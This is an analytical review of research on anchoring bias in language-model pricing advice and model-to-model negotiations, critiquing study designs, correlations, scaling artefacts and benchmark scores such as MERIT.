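| About 20% below and above the model's own median | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| About 55% below and above it | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| $10 and $160 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Both models gave less weight to implausible prices, as a good adviser would. Although the slopes were small, some of the shifts were large. GPT's average recommendation rose by $11.42 when the suggestion was $70 and by $17.76 when it was $90. Even a suggestion of $1,000 raised it by $5.55, compared with $0.48 for Claude.

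Both models followed a suggestion more closely when it came from McKinsey than when it came from an intern. For suggestions 20% above and below the median, Claude's slope was 0.63 for McKinsey and 0.30 for the intern, while GPT's was 0.81 and 0.52. Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that the source made little difference to GPT at the higher price, because its recommendation rose by about $11 whoever made the suggestion, but comparing the high and low suggestions, as the slopes do, leads to a different conclusion.

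The discrepancy arises because the intern's sentence raised GPT's price even when the suggestion was $58, the model's own median. The average recommendation rose by $6.07 to about $63, which is $5 above the suggested price. Anchoring on 58 can't explain that, so the sentence must have had some other effect, and the prompt without a sentence was not a neutral control. A control that mentioned the intern but gave no price would have helped separate that effect from anchoring.

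Timing had the largest effect. In another part of the experiment, the model first gave its own price, then the user asked whether it was sure and passed on the suggestion. When the suggestion was $78, Claude switched to exactly that price in 97.5% of conversations, compared with 14.8% when the suggestion came before its answer. It also rewrote its justification to fit the new price. In one conversation, it raised its price from $48 to an intern's suggested $160 and began describing the shirt as a luxury product. GPT switched to its equivalent suggestion, $70, in 32.1% of conversations, and in 68.1% after up to five challenges. Neither model accepted a suggestion of $1,000.

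This comparison doesn't isolate timing, because the late suggestion came with a challenge to the model's answer. Asking "are you sure?" without a new price, and giving the new price without the question, would show how much of the change each caused.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef also tried Gemini 3 Flash, but dropped it because its answers were unreliable and showed little or no systematic response to the suggestions. That may have been right, but it means we can't tell from the two models they kept how common the weakness is.

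### What happens inside a model

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and an anchor changes these probabilities. Valencia-Clavijo measured this directly by scoring every answer from 0% to 100% instead of recording only the one the model picked. In the multiple-choice test by Owusu and colleagues, the slot-machine number made the matching option more probable relative to the correct one in all four models tested.

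The researchers also looked for the parts of the network responsible for the anchoring effect. They ran the control prompt, kept the signals in selected connections, and replaced the rest with signals from the anchored prompt. If the model still favoured the correct answer as strongly as before, the selected connections were the ones responsible. With the best method, small sets of connections recovered most of the difference between the two prompts. High and low anchors acted through nearly the same layers.

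It is less clear which layers of a model anchoring depends on. Huang and colleagues describe anchoring as shallow because the anchor's tokens mattered only before the middle layers, but they traced just ten questions in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Owusu and colleagues also found that early layers mattered most in Llama, but in Qwen the middle and late layers mattered more. So anchoring seems to be shallow in Llama but not in language models generally.

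Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that confident models resist irrelevant numbers even when their own answer is wrong. A model can therefore resist an anchor without judging value well. Their finding also fits the contrast in gpt-oss-120B between familiar facts and invented quantities.

The reason models respond to irrelevant numbers is still conjecture. *CBEval* (2024) suggests that anchoring is a side effect of in-context learning, the ability to pick up patterns from the prompt. A model that sees several high numbers continues with another high number. Claude's tendency to adopt the exact suggested price looks like this kind of copying. GPT-5.4 Mini's behaviour fits this explanation less well. When the suggestion was $70, 85% of its recommendations were within $2 of that price, but only 7% matched it exactly.

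Another conjecture is that models learn anchoring from human text, which contains many anchored judgements. If so, we might expect them to learn other human biases too. But in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, anchoring was the only bias tested that consistently ran in the human direction, and almost all the others were reversed. The model gpt-oss-120B also either ignored the anchor or repeated it, whereas people with partial knowledge usually end up somewhere in between. Neither result rules out the conjecture. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on text with and without anchored human judgements.

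### From valuations to bargaining

A model that passes the random-number test may still handle opening offers badly. It may ignore a number from a slot machine because the number is obviously irrelevant to the price, yet put too much trust in a seller who says that 120 is fair. Failing the test is more informative because it reveals an error in valuation. But the size of that error doesn't predict how much the agent will overpay, because a firm limit from the principal could make the error harmless and several rounds of offers could make it worse.

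The test also involves no concessions, so an agent that concedes by a fixed rule could show zero shift in its valuation and still pay more whenever the seller opens higher.

The pricing experiment comes closer to a negotiation because the user pushes back after the model has named a price. But the user is the model's client, and an adviser may have good reason to defer to a client who passes on a manager's view, a reason that doesn't apply to a seller. Claude's readiness to switch from $65 to $78 is a good reason to test how it responds to repeated demands from an opponent, though it might well hold out longer if it knows it is facing one.

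## Reading records of past negotiations

The easiest way to study how models respond to an opponent is to look at negotiations they have already held. Researchers have two models haggle many times, record the first and last price each time, and calculate the correlation between the two prices, which is usually high. Anchoring would produce a high correlation, but so would several other factors, and published studies differ a lot in how many of these they rule out.

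### The first result

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, an open-source platform on which models bargain with each other. In its price game, the seller is told what an object cost to make, the buyer is told the most it will pay, and the seller names the first price. Two copies of GPT-4 played 100 games, with the seller's cost drawn at random between 20 and 40 and the buyer's limit between 60 and 80. The rank correlation between first and final price was 0.716, and the researchers concluded that the first price was a strong anchor.

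A rank correlation compares the order of the games by first price with their order by final price. It is 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated, and the size of the differences doesn't affect it. If openings range from 50 to 70 and final prices rise from 48.0 to 48.4 in the same order, the correlation is 1, although each extra unit on the opening costs the buyer only 0.02. So a principal can't work out from a correlation of 0.716 how much money is at stake.

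The seller's cost is a bigger problem because it can affect both the opening offer and the final price. Suppose sellers always open 20 above their cost, but would settle 10 above it whatever they opened at. Sellers with costs of 20, 30 and 40 then open at 40, 50 and 60 and sell at 30, 40 and 50. Opening offers and final prices are perfectly correlated, even though the opening has no effect on the price.

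Bianchi and colleagues also found that each new proposal correlated strongly with the average of the previous two, one from each side. They took this as a sign that the agents split the difference, but almost any haggling would show this pattern. A buyer who has offered 30 to a seller asking 50 will normally go somewhere in between, and both 32 and the midpoint, 40, fit the pattern.

Another of their tests is more informative because they deliberately changed one thing, giving buyers a limit about ten times the seller's cost. These buyers answered the seller's first price with a *higher* one in 41% of games, compared with 11% for ordinary buyers, and telling them to be self-interested made no significant difference. Offering more than the seller asked is bad bargaining, but it isn't anchoring on the seller's price, because the buyers went past that price towards their own limit. The researchers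 suggest that GPT-4 treated meeting in the middle as necessary for success.

### The 2025 replication

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, repeated the anchoring experiment with models current in late 2025. They used the same ranges for the limits and again ran 100 games of self-play, in which a model bargains with a copy of itself. The rank correlation was about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They conclude that better reasoning has not removed the bias.

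They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The main games used 0.7.

| Temperature | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

These checks show that the correlation doesn't depend on one setting, but they don't show what causes it. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same reply to the same prompt, so the games differ almost entirely because the limits differ. The correlation of 0.90 for Gemini therefore mostly reflects how the limits affect both the opening and final prices. The increase for Claude is more informative because higher temperatures should add random variation to the openings that is unrelated to the seller's cost. If final prices follow that variation too, the opening probably does have some effect on them. Checking this would require comparing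 games with the same limits.

The sellers' openings also clustered on a few round numbers, especially 50, across a wide range of costs. Ríos and colleagues call this semantic anchoring. The sellers weren't responding to anything the other side proposed, so it isn't evidence that they are susceptible to an opponent. But if sellers open at 50 whatever their costs, cost is a less convincing explanation for a correlation between first and final prices than it was in the 2024 example.

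### How scaling can create a correlation

Bianchi and colleagues correlated the prices themselves. Ríos and colleagues first rescaled them:

scaled price = (price − seller's limit) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

A scaled price of 0 is the seller's limit and 1 is the buyer's. There is a good reason to do this, since a price of 50 is excellent for a seller whose cost is 20 and mediocre for one whose cost is 40. But the same two limits now enter both the scaled opening and the scaled final price. Suppose that every game opens at 50 and closes at 48:

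| Seller's limit | Buyer's limit | Scaled opening | Scaled final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 70 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The scaled prices are perfectly correlated, although the opening never varied and so cannot explain any difference between the games.

Real prices vary, so suppose instead that openings average 50 and final prices average 45, each with a standard deviation of 3, and that they are unrelated to each other and to the limits. If the limits come from the ranges that Ríos and colleagues used, the correlation between the scaled prices is still about 0.6. With a standard deviation of 1, it is about 0.9. This artefact can therefore be larger when sellers' openings cluster more tightly.

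Karl Pearson described the problem in 1897, when he showed that weakly correlated bone measurements had correlations of about 0.5 after he divided them by a shared third measurement. Kronmal (1993), in *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited*, complains that researchers have largely ignored such warnings.

None of this proves that the replication's result is an artefact. The openings did vary, and many games did end near the seller's first price. The points lie close to the line where the scaled final price equals the scaled opening. Scaling cannot have caused this, because two scaled prices from the same game are equal only if the original prices are.

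It is less clear whether the buyers made a mistake. The average limits were 30 for sellers and 70 for buyers, so a price of 50 splits the average surplus equally, and a buyer with a limit of 70 gains 20 by paying it. The buyer lost money only if it could have got a better price by pushing harder, or if it would also have accepted an opening offer of 65.

Anyone with the logs could remove the scaling problem by fitting the original prices to this equation:

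final price = *a* + *b* × opening + *c* × seller's limit + *d* × buyer's limit

The coefficient *b* estimates how much the final price changes with the opening offer among games with the same limits. If nearly all sellers open at 50, the estimate will be imprecise, which will show up as a wide confidence interval.

### One correlation for two kinds of buyer

The supply-chain study by Liang and Xu shows how separating cases that differ affects a correlation. Its buyers knew whether demand was high or low, and those who opened asked for about twice as much when it was high. The buyer opened in 1,080 games and the seller in another 1,080. The correlations below are between the opening and final contract terms.

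| Who opened, and which term | All games | High demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, quantity | 0.911 | 0.349 | 0.310 |
| Buyer, payment | 0.862 | 0.687 | 0.628 |
| Seller, quantity | 0.164 | 0.435 | 0.269 |
| Seller, payment | 0.381 | 0.725 | 0.478 |

When buyers opened, the correlation between opening and final quantity across all games was 0.911, so the opening quantity accounted for 83% of the variation in final quantity. It accounted for only about 12% among high-demand games and 10% among low-demand games. Most of the overall correlation therefore comes from the gap between the two groups, which reflects accurate information about demand.

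However, the smaller correlations don't prove that the openings had a weak effect. Openings vary less within a group than across both groups, and a narrower range lowers a correlation even if a given change in the opening has the same effect. Calculating slopes within each group would avoid this problem.

When sellers opened, pooling had the opposite effect and hid part of the relationship between the opening offer and the final quantity. A seller who doesn't know the demand makes similar offers to both kinds of buyer, but the final quantities differ widely between them for reasons unrelated to the opening. Someone who saw only the pooled figure of 0.164 would conclude that sellers' openings hardly mattered, although the figure is 0.435 when demand is high.

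In every group, final payments followed their opening values more closely than final quantities did. Liang and Xu say payment remains anchored to the opening proposal. That may be correct, but each group still mixes nine models and four patience settings, which determine how quickly a deal loses value to each side with every extra round. Both agents knew these settings. A patient buyer can reasonably open low and hold out for a low payment, so opening and final payments can correlate without any bias. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in the buyer's share that the experimental design could explain, though that was only 14% of all the variation. Results also differed by model, with Qwen3-Max buyers taking 91% of the surplus in self-play and GPT-5.2 buyers taking 38%.

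The experiment has 15 games for each combination of model, demand, patience and opener. Correlating the payments within each group of 15 and then averaging the results would remove the differences between combinations. Any remaining correlation would be much better evidence of anchoring.

The researchers decided who opened, so the comparison between buyer-first and seller-first negotiations doesn't need this treatment. Buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did. If making the first offer gave a large advantage, we would expect a larger gap. The openings may have been too moderate to have much effect, or the first counteroffer may have had an equally strong effect in the other direction.

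### Other shared causes

A tough agent may both open aggressively and concede slowly, and its better price may come from the slow concessions rather than the opening. Liang and Xu partly attribute Gemini-3-Pro's strong results against other companies' models to aggressive anchoring. But when the buyer was the more patient side, Gemini raised its offers by only about $2.10 per unit, while Qwen3-Max raised its offers about 2.6 times as much. The results don't separate the effect of Gemini's openings from that of its small concessions.

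*Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) compared a new thinking method with another for Qwen and DeepSeek models in a price-bargaining task. With the new method, opening offers were lower by 3.74% of the listing price, and agreed prices were lower by 1.95%. The new method could also have changed how the agents argued and when they gave way, so the ratio of these two differences, 0.52, doesn't isolate the effect of opening offers on agreed prices.

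The same experiments included a donation task, which gives better evidence about openings. With some simulated donors, the model's opening reply mentioned an amount below $1 under the old method but not under the new one. Those donors gave an average of $0.21 more to Qwen and $0.16 more to DeepSeek under the new method. Where neither opening mentioned such a low amount, donations were similar or slightly lower under the new method. The gain appeared only where the openings differed, although the rest of the conversation may have differed too.

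What the agents know also affects both first and last offers. In the game that Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran, agents that knew the other side's limit made less aggressive opening offers. When only one side knew the other's limit, that side's last offers were also worse for itself than when both sides knew both limits, by 13% of the bargaining zone for sellers and 21% for buyers. Mixing these games would produce a correlation between first and last offers even if no agent responded to the opponent's opening.

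In real markets, the owner's instructions can have the same effect. Anthropic's *Project Deal* was a marketplace where Claude agents traded people's belongings. Claude interviewed participants about what they wanted to sell, at what price, and how their agent should negotiate, and their answers went into the agents' prompts. Someone with a valuable bicycle may well ask for both a high opening price and a firm negotiating style. The agents ran in four parallel channels, so the same owner's instructions should appear more than once. Comparing sales of the same item across channels would remove differences between items and owners, but not differences between the models used.

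Comparing final terms only among completed deals causes a different kind of error. *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026) reports a bargaining experiment in which more aggressive first offers made agreement less likely, but the terms were better when the parties did agree. Some of that improvement could be a selection effect, since the parties who would have bargained hardest may be the ones who walked away. Selection matters little in Liang and Xu's games, because 98.9% of them ended in agreement.

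### When the first price matters more than preferences

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, by Romain Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce, avoids several of these problems. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, two copies of Qwen3-235B bargained over ten terms, including delivery date, warranty and interior. The researchers drew each side's weights at random. Final prices followed the first price much more closely than they followed the agents' price weights.

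This is stronger evidence than a correlation alone because it compares the opening offer with something else that should affect the outcome. A buyer who cares a lot about price should concede on colour or delivery in return for a lower price. The permitted price range for a sedan was the same in every game, from $20,000 to $45,000 for buyers and from $25,000 to $55,000 for sellers, so neither differences in price limits nor scaling can explain the result.

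The other terms also suggest that the agents weren't trading well. When the two sides wanted different options for a feature such as the interior, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave way on the model of car or its interior got almost nothing in return, as their prices differed by less than $1,000 on average from those in deals where the buyer gave way.

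The result still does not establish a cause, because the first prices were not assigned at random and the 123 games mix four conditions that differed in what the agents knew about each other's preferences. Equal concessions could also explain the result.

The prompts may also have contributed. Both agents' prompts included a statement that making a deal was important and, from turn 16, an instruction to converge. Preferences were sorted into three tiers (critical, important and flexible), so an agent couldn't distinguish between two weights in the same tier, which weakens any link between the exact weights and the price. The prompts also contained an example offer of about $35,000 for a truck. This is the midpoint of the range in which a sedan could sell, so the example may have influenced some first prices. Rerunning the games with a different example would show whether it did.

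Cosentino and colleagues then tried to fix the poor trading with a prompt. Before each offer, both agents had to name something to concede, something to demand in return, and a package combining the two. Among agents who knew each other's preferences, the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, though with 100 games in each condition, the difference could be chance. The deals were no more efficient, and there was also no clear gain when they repeated the test with DeepSeek-R1.

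In one game, the buyer offered to settle the down payment at 15% in exchange for a trade-in value of $7,000. The seller replied by offering free accessories and a trade-in value of $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible exchange, but the second undid the first. The plan failed to remedy poor trading, but the researchers don't report whether it weakened the link between first and final price, so this isn't a direct test of a defence against anchoring.

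### Accepting the first proposal

If an agent accepts the first offer, the opening and final prices are the same. A record with many such deals will show a strong correlation between the two prices even if no agent adjusted an estimate.

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, studied this kind of deference in a game where two agents draw on a common supply of materials for private projects. The agents exchange up to five messages each, then simultaneously choose what to buy. If their combined requests exceed the supply, both get nothing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games of four rounds each.

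In 12.9% of rounds, one agent told the other how much to take, typically in its first message. The agents need to exchange at least three messages to work out the best joint plan, so these proposals came too early to be well informed. In the first round of games where the projects stayed the same throughout, agents followed 20.4% of them exactly. Across the experiment, Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted 44% of such proposals, Qwen 3.5 Flash 32% and GPT-5 mini 21%.

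The researchers call this compliance costly, but their figures give limited support for that. Of the first-round proposals that agents followed exactly, 60% led to the best joint result, compared with about 52% across all rounds and pairs of models. Following an early proposal looks worse in the setting where the projects changed every round, since only 41% of followed proposals led to the best result there. The right comparison would be with the same agents in the same situation, made to keep talking before they decide.

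Giving the agents more information didn't stop them from repeating earlier plans. In 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, Yao and colleagues showed both agents all the projects from the start. Needless equal splits fell from 5.0% to 1.7%, but the rate of repeating an earlier plan that worked but wasn't the best rose from 23.1% to 46.7%. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the way the agents interact. Caution is another possible explanation, because a plan that worked last time is safe, while a failed attempt to improve on it leaves both agents with nothing.

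### A checklist for reading a record

- Find out who chose the opening and what they knew. If the seller chose it knowing its own cost, expect some correlation even with a buyer who ignores openings.
- Ask for the original prices alongside any scaled ones, and count how many different openings there were.
- Compare games with the same limits, models, instructions and information, and report the slope within each group as well as the correlation.
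- Count the failed negotiations after each level of opening, and the deals in which someone accepted the first offer.
- Look at the counteroffers round by round, to tell a response to the opening from concessions by a fixed rule.
- Read the prompts for example prices and for instructions to reach a deal.
- Check whether anything changed the opening independently of the seller's situation. If nothing did, treat the result as a reason to run an experiment, not as a measurement of susceptibility.

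## Changing the opening offer in negotiations between models

Unlike records of past negotiations, an experiment can show whether a high opening offer causes a high final price. The tester picks the seller's opening offer at random, lets the two models bargain and compares the final prices. Suppose the seller opens the same sale at 110 in half the runs and at 130 in the other half. If the average final prices are 82 and 88, each extra unit in the opening offer raised the final price by 0.30 on average.

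### What to hold fixed

The tester should change only the opening offer between the two sets of runs and keep everything else the same, including the item, both reservation prices, what each side knows, the models, the instructions, the order of play and the number of rounds. It also helps if the tester writes the seller's first message and changes only the price in it, because a model that writes its own message may justify a higher price with a longer sales pitch.

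Researchers often vary something other than the opening. Miceli-Barone and colleagues, for example, varied what the agents knew. Among agents that didn't know the other side's limit, 66% of buyers and 71% of sellers opened beyond it, compared with 5–7% when both sides knew both limits. The uninformed agents also made better last offers, but their openings may not be the reason, because knowing the limit can also change when an agent concedes.

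Even a well-controlled experiment measures the behaviour of both models, because the seller is also a language model and rereads its own opening before each later offer. A seller that opened at 130 may come down more slowly than one that opened at 110, in which case the buyer pays more even if its own bids do not change. The 0.30 is therefore the effect of the opening on the whole negotiation, not the buyer's response slope. A principal can use it to estimate what aggressive openings cost, but an engineer checking whether the buyer is at fault needs the buyer's counteroffers.

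### Sellers instructed to open high

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, ran the most detailed experiment of this kind. They took 161 items from CraigslistBargain, a collection of haggling dialogues that supplies a target price for each side. Two models bargained over each item twice, with different randomly chosen personalities, which makes 322 simulations per condition. There were three conditions:

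- an ordinary seller, with no instruction about anchoring
- a seller with an instruction to use the anchoring effect by opening above its target price
- the same seller, facing a buyer with a warning about the tactic

In an earlier experiment, Tian Xia and colleagues set the anchor at a fixed multiple of the target price. Takenami and colleagues let the seller choose the amount, to make the results more general.

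They scored each price *p* with two utilities:

seller's utility = (*p* − seller's minimum) / (seller's target − seller's minimum)

buyer's utility = (buyer's maximum − *p*) / (buyer's maximum − buyer's target)

A utility of 1 means that a side got its target price, and 0 means that it got its limit. The dataset doesn't include limits, so the researchers set the seller's minimum 30% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's target, and the buyer's maximum 70% of the way. For an apartment with targets of $1,530 and $2,550, the limits are $1,836 and $2,244. A price of $2,150 gives the buyer a utility of (2,244 − 2,150)/(2,244 − 1,530) = 0.13. With limits set this way, the two utilities always add up to 0.57, so the buyer's utility determines the seller's.

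The table shows the buyer's average utility when the same model played both sides.

| Model | Ordinary seller | Seller instructed to open high | Buyer also warned | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | −0.21 | 24% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.42 | −0.21 | −0.02 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.19 | 49% |

All the differences between conditions are large and statistically significant. With GPT-4o on both sides, the average price rose from 73% to 99% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's target. With Llama 3, it rose from 41% to 85%.

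Takenami and colleagues call the fall in the buyer's utility its susceptibility to the anchoring effect. This differs from susceptibility as a slope because they neither divide by the change in the opening nor subtract the part of the response that the opening justified. The fall was 0.63 for Llama 3 and 0.37 for GPT-4o, but each buyer faced a seller running the same model, and each seller chose how far above its target to open. Without the division, Llama 3's larger fall could mean that it is the weaker buyer or that it opens higher as a seller.

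The negative utilities also look worse than they are, because no buyer had a limit to break. The prompt gave the buyer a target price and said it could pay more if the item was "really good" or came with other perks, wording that the researchers chose to keep negotiations from breaking down. A buyer that pays the seller's full target has bargained badly but hasn't disobeyed these instructions. The size of the utilities also depends on where the invented limits are set. If the buyer's maximum were equal to the seller's target, GPT-4o's loss would be 0.26 instead of 0.37 at the same prices. The direction of the effect doesn't depend on this choice.

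Averaging utilities gives a lot of weight to items whose targets are close together. One dollar changes the buyer's utility by 0.71 for a stool with targets of $13 and $15, but by only 0.0014 for the apartment. A firm that wants to know how much it loses to anchoring should therefore also ask for the loss in dollars.

### One apartment at four prices

Takenami and colleagues print four dialogues about the apartment, all with the same pair of personalities. GPT-4o is the seller in each.

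| Buyer and condition | Seller's offers ($) | Buyer's bids ($) | Final price ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary seller | 2,550; 2,300; 2,150 | 1,530; 1,900 | 2,150 |
| GPT-4o, seller instructed to open high | 2,750; 2,650; 2,450 | 1,530; 1,900 | 2,450 |
| GPT-4o, warned | 2,850; 2,750; 2,550; 2,400 | 1,530; 1,900; 2,100 | 2,400 |
| o1, warned | 2,850; 2,550; 2,250; 2,050 | 1,530; 1,800; 1,850; 1,950 | 1,950 |

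GPT-4o made the same first two bids whatever the opening, though in the second dialogue it suggested a range of $1,800 to $2,000. Its response slope over those two rounds was zero, so a tester who looked only at counteroffers would have called it resistant. The $300 difference between the first two dialogues came from the prices it accepted, which were $250 above its last bid with the ordinary seller and $550 above its last bid with the other. A test therefore has to record acceptances as well as bids.

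The seller with the anchoring instruction also conceded less. After the buyer's bid of $1,530, it lowered its price by only $100, while the ordinary seller lowered its price by $250. Its opening price was $200 higher than the ordinary seller's, but its final price was $300 higher, which is hard to explain by the opening number alone. Chance may have contributed, since these are single conversations and the models ran at a temperature of 1.0. But the prompt also explained anchoring and told the seller to use it "to gain an advantage", which could make a model bargain harder throughout. The experiment therefore measures the effect of instructing a seller to use the tactic. Giving both sellers the same prompt and inserting the opening price for them would better isolate the effect of the price itself.

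The deals also differed slightly in their terms. At $2,450 the seller offered to discuss including utilities or a more flexible lease, and the buyer had already said it would stretch its budget for such perks. Some of the extra $300 may have paid for them. However, the o1 buyer got utilities included at $1,950.

### What the warning did

The warned buyers' prompt contained a warning that the seller would open high and advice to keep the target price in mind, answer a very high opening with a low counteroffer, and ask the seller to justify the price. Even so, the four models in the first table recovered only 16% to 49% of what they had lost.

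In one respect, the loss that remained after the warning is better evidence of bias than the original loss. An unwarned buyer might reasonably infer from an opening of $2,850 that the seller has a high limit. A warned buyer knows that the seller deliberately inflated the price, so the opening should count for much less. However, bias may not explain all of the remaining loss, because the buyer doesn't know how much the price was inflated and the seller may also be bargaining harder in later rounds.

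The part that the buyers recovered is harder to interpret because advice to bid low and question the price would help against any seller. The warning may have made the buyers tougher without making them less susceptible to anchoring. Takenami and colleagues didn't test warned buyers against ordinary sellers. If the warning raised the buyer's utility by 0.06 there too, tougher bargaining would explain all of GPT-4o's improvement.

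### Buyers who paid more and didn't mind

After each negotiation, both agents answered 16 questions on a seven-point scale about their satisfaction with the outcome, themselves, the process and the relationship. GPT-4o and Llama 3 buyers gave slightly higher average ratings on all four groups of questions when the seller opened high. GPT-4o's rating of the process, for example, rose from 5.30 to 5.42. GPT-4's ratings hardly changed. The researchers read 50 pairs of GPT-4o negotiations, and in 32 pairs the buyer was more satisfied when the seller opened high.

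Takenami and colleagues suggest that the buyers saw the seller's concessions as their own success, which fits the apartment dialogues. The buyer who paid $2,450 rated its own outcome at 4, a point lower than the buyer who paid $2,150, but viewed the process more favorably. The experiments that Petrowsky and colleagues pooled showed that people tend to react the other way, and some walk away from the negotiation. A seller facing one of these models would have had less reason to worry about such reactions.

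The ratings are unstable, though. When the researchers showed GPT-4o the saved dialogues and asked the same questions again, the buyer's rating of the process with ordinary sellers changed to 5.96, a larger shift than any difference between the conditions. The high-opening dialogues still received slightly higher ratings. It would be unwise to treat these ratings as evidence of feelings, but they show that a principal can't rely on an agent's own account of a negotiation to find out that the agent overpaid.

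### Reasoning models as buyers

Takenami and colleagues also tried two reasoning models as buyers, OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ, which write out a long chain of thought before they reply. GPT-4o sold to both GPT-4o and o1, and Qwen2.5 sold to both Qwen2.5 and QwQ. Because the two buyers in each pair faced the same seller, this comparison is fairer than the self-play results.

| Buyer | Utility with ordinary seller | Loss when the seller opened high | Loss when also warned |
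|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

According to the paper's summary, reasoning models are less prone to the anchoring effect. Without a warning, this held for QwQ but not for o1, which lost as much as GPT-4o did. With 322 simulations per condition, the difference between o1's loss and GPT-4o's is uncertain by roughly 0.06 in either direction, so noise is unlikely to be hiding an advantage for o1 anywhere near QwQ's 0.15.

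o1 was a tougher negotiator than GPT-4o against both sellers. It did better by 0.25 against the ordinary seller and by 0.22 against the one who opened high, so its lead in the high-opening negotiations is not evidence that it resisted the anchor. The researchers' reading of individual dialogues has the same problem. Among 50 cases where both models were warned and faced the same opening, o1 paid less in 35, but it would probably have paid less in many of those without any anchor.

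QwQ was a tougher negotiator than Qwen2.5 and was less affected by the high opening offer. The researchers attribute this to longer deliberation, since QwQ is based on Qwen2.5. But QwQ also had further training, which may have changed how it bargains in other ways. Varying the amount of reasoning within one model would be a better test, but Takenami and colleagues ran o1 only at its highest reasoning setting. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* varied the amount of reasoning, though on estimation questions, and found no reduction in anchoring.

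The warning helped both reasoning models more than it helped GPT-4o, halving o1's loss and eliminating QwQ's. They may have better identified the purpose of the opening offer, or better followed the bargaining tips. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's: these two reasoning models made good use of a warning that came with advice, and one of them also resisted the opening offer better without the warning.

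Personality made no detectable difference. Across six models and five traits, including agreeableness and neuroticism, the rank correlations between a buyer's trait and its loss ranged from −0.09 to 0.10. Loss on a single item is a noisy measure, which pulls correlations towards zero, so a weak relationship could have gone undetected. Still, these results don't support choosing an agent's personality to make it resistant to anchoring.

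### Two asking prices for a camera

In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) varied the opening price. Their benchmark, AgoraBench, has two models bargain in nine market settings, some of which include deception, monopoly or payment by instalments. In the simplest setting, the seller of a camera opened at $550 in one version and $520 in another, and in a third the buyer named the first price. In one of the printed camera dialogues, the seller's cost is $400 and the buyer's limit is $500, so both asking prices were probably too high for the buyer to accept.

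| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens | Extra price per extra dollar of opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.6 | $432.1 | $422.6 | $0.42 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.2 | $455.4 | $434.7 | $0.49 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.4 | $476.0 | $485.6 | $0.18 |

All three buyers paid more after the higher opening. But each average comes from about ten negotiations, and Oh and colleagues don't report how much the prices varied. If the prices behind each average had a standard deviation of $20, the standard error of the difference between two averages would be about $9, while the observed differences are $5 to $15. The agreement between the three models is therefore stronger evidence than any one model's slope.

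The asking price was also part of the seller's instructions. In one dialogue, the seller's private notes mention the listed price of $550 as the starting point. A seller with a lower list price may settle for less whatever the buyer does, so the slopes again reflect both agents' behavior.

Opening first helped two of the buyers, which Oh and colleagues describe as a potential first-mover advantage. But Gemini 1.5 Flash paid more when it opened than when the seller opened at either price. Going first only gives a buyer the chance to set a low anchor, which it misses if it opens near its own limit.

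Oh and colleagues also report what they call unstable anchoring. A GPT-4o mini buyer with a limit of $500 answered an opening offer of $550 with $480, then lowered its offer to $475 and $450 before returning to $480, which the seller accepted. Such reversals may make a buyer's position less credible, as they argue, but the first bid probably cost this buyer more because it immediately conceded four-fifths of the bargaining zone. Reversals also complicate measurement, because the response slope depends on which of the four bids the tester uses.

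The seller in that dialogue refused $450 on the grounds that it was below its cost, although its private reasoning had begun with a cost of $400. An agent that loses track of its own limit can fail even if the opening offer doesn't influence it, and a test that records only prices would miss this error.

### A score that rewards discounts

Oh and colleagues rate buyers with a score called MERIT, whose weights they fitted to people's choices between pairs of negotiations. It adds up three terms: the buyer's surplus as a share of the bargaining zone, how closely the product matches the one the buyer wanted, and "negotiation power", which they define as

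negotiation power = (opening price − final price) / (opening price − seller's cost)

This term makes MERIT a poor measure of resistance. If the seller's cost is $400 and the buyer pays $450, negotiation power is 0.58 after an opening of $520 and 0.67 after an opening of $550. The buyer pays the same price for the same camera but scores higher because the seller opened higher. The satisfied buyers in the Kyoto experiment seem to have judged their deals similarly.

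MERIT also gives a lot of credit for closing a deal. A buyer who pays its entire $500 limit after an opening offer of $550 scores 1.40 out of 3 despite gaining nothing, while a buyer who walks away scores zero.

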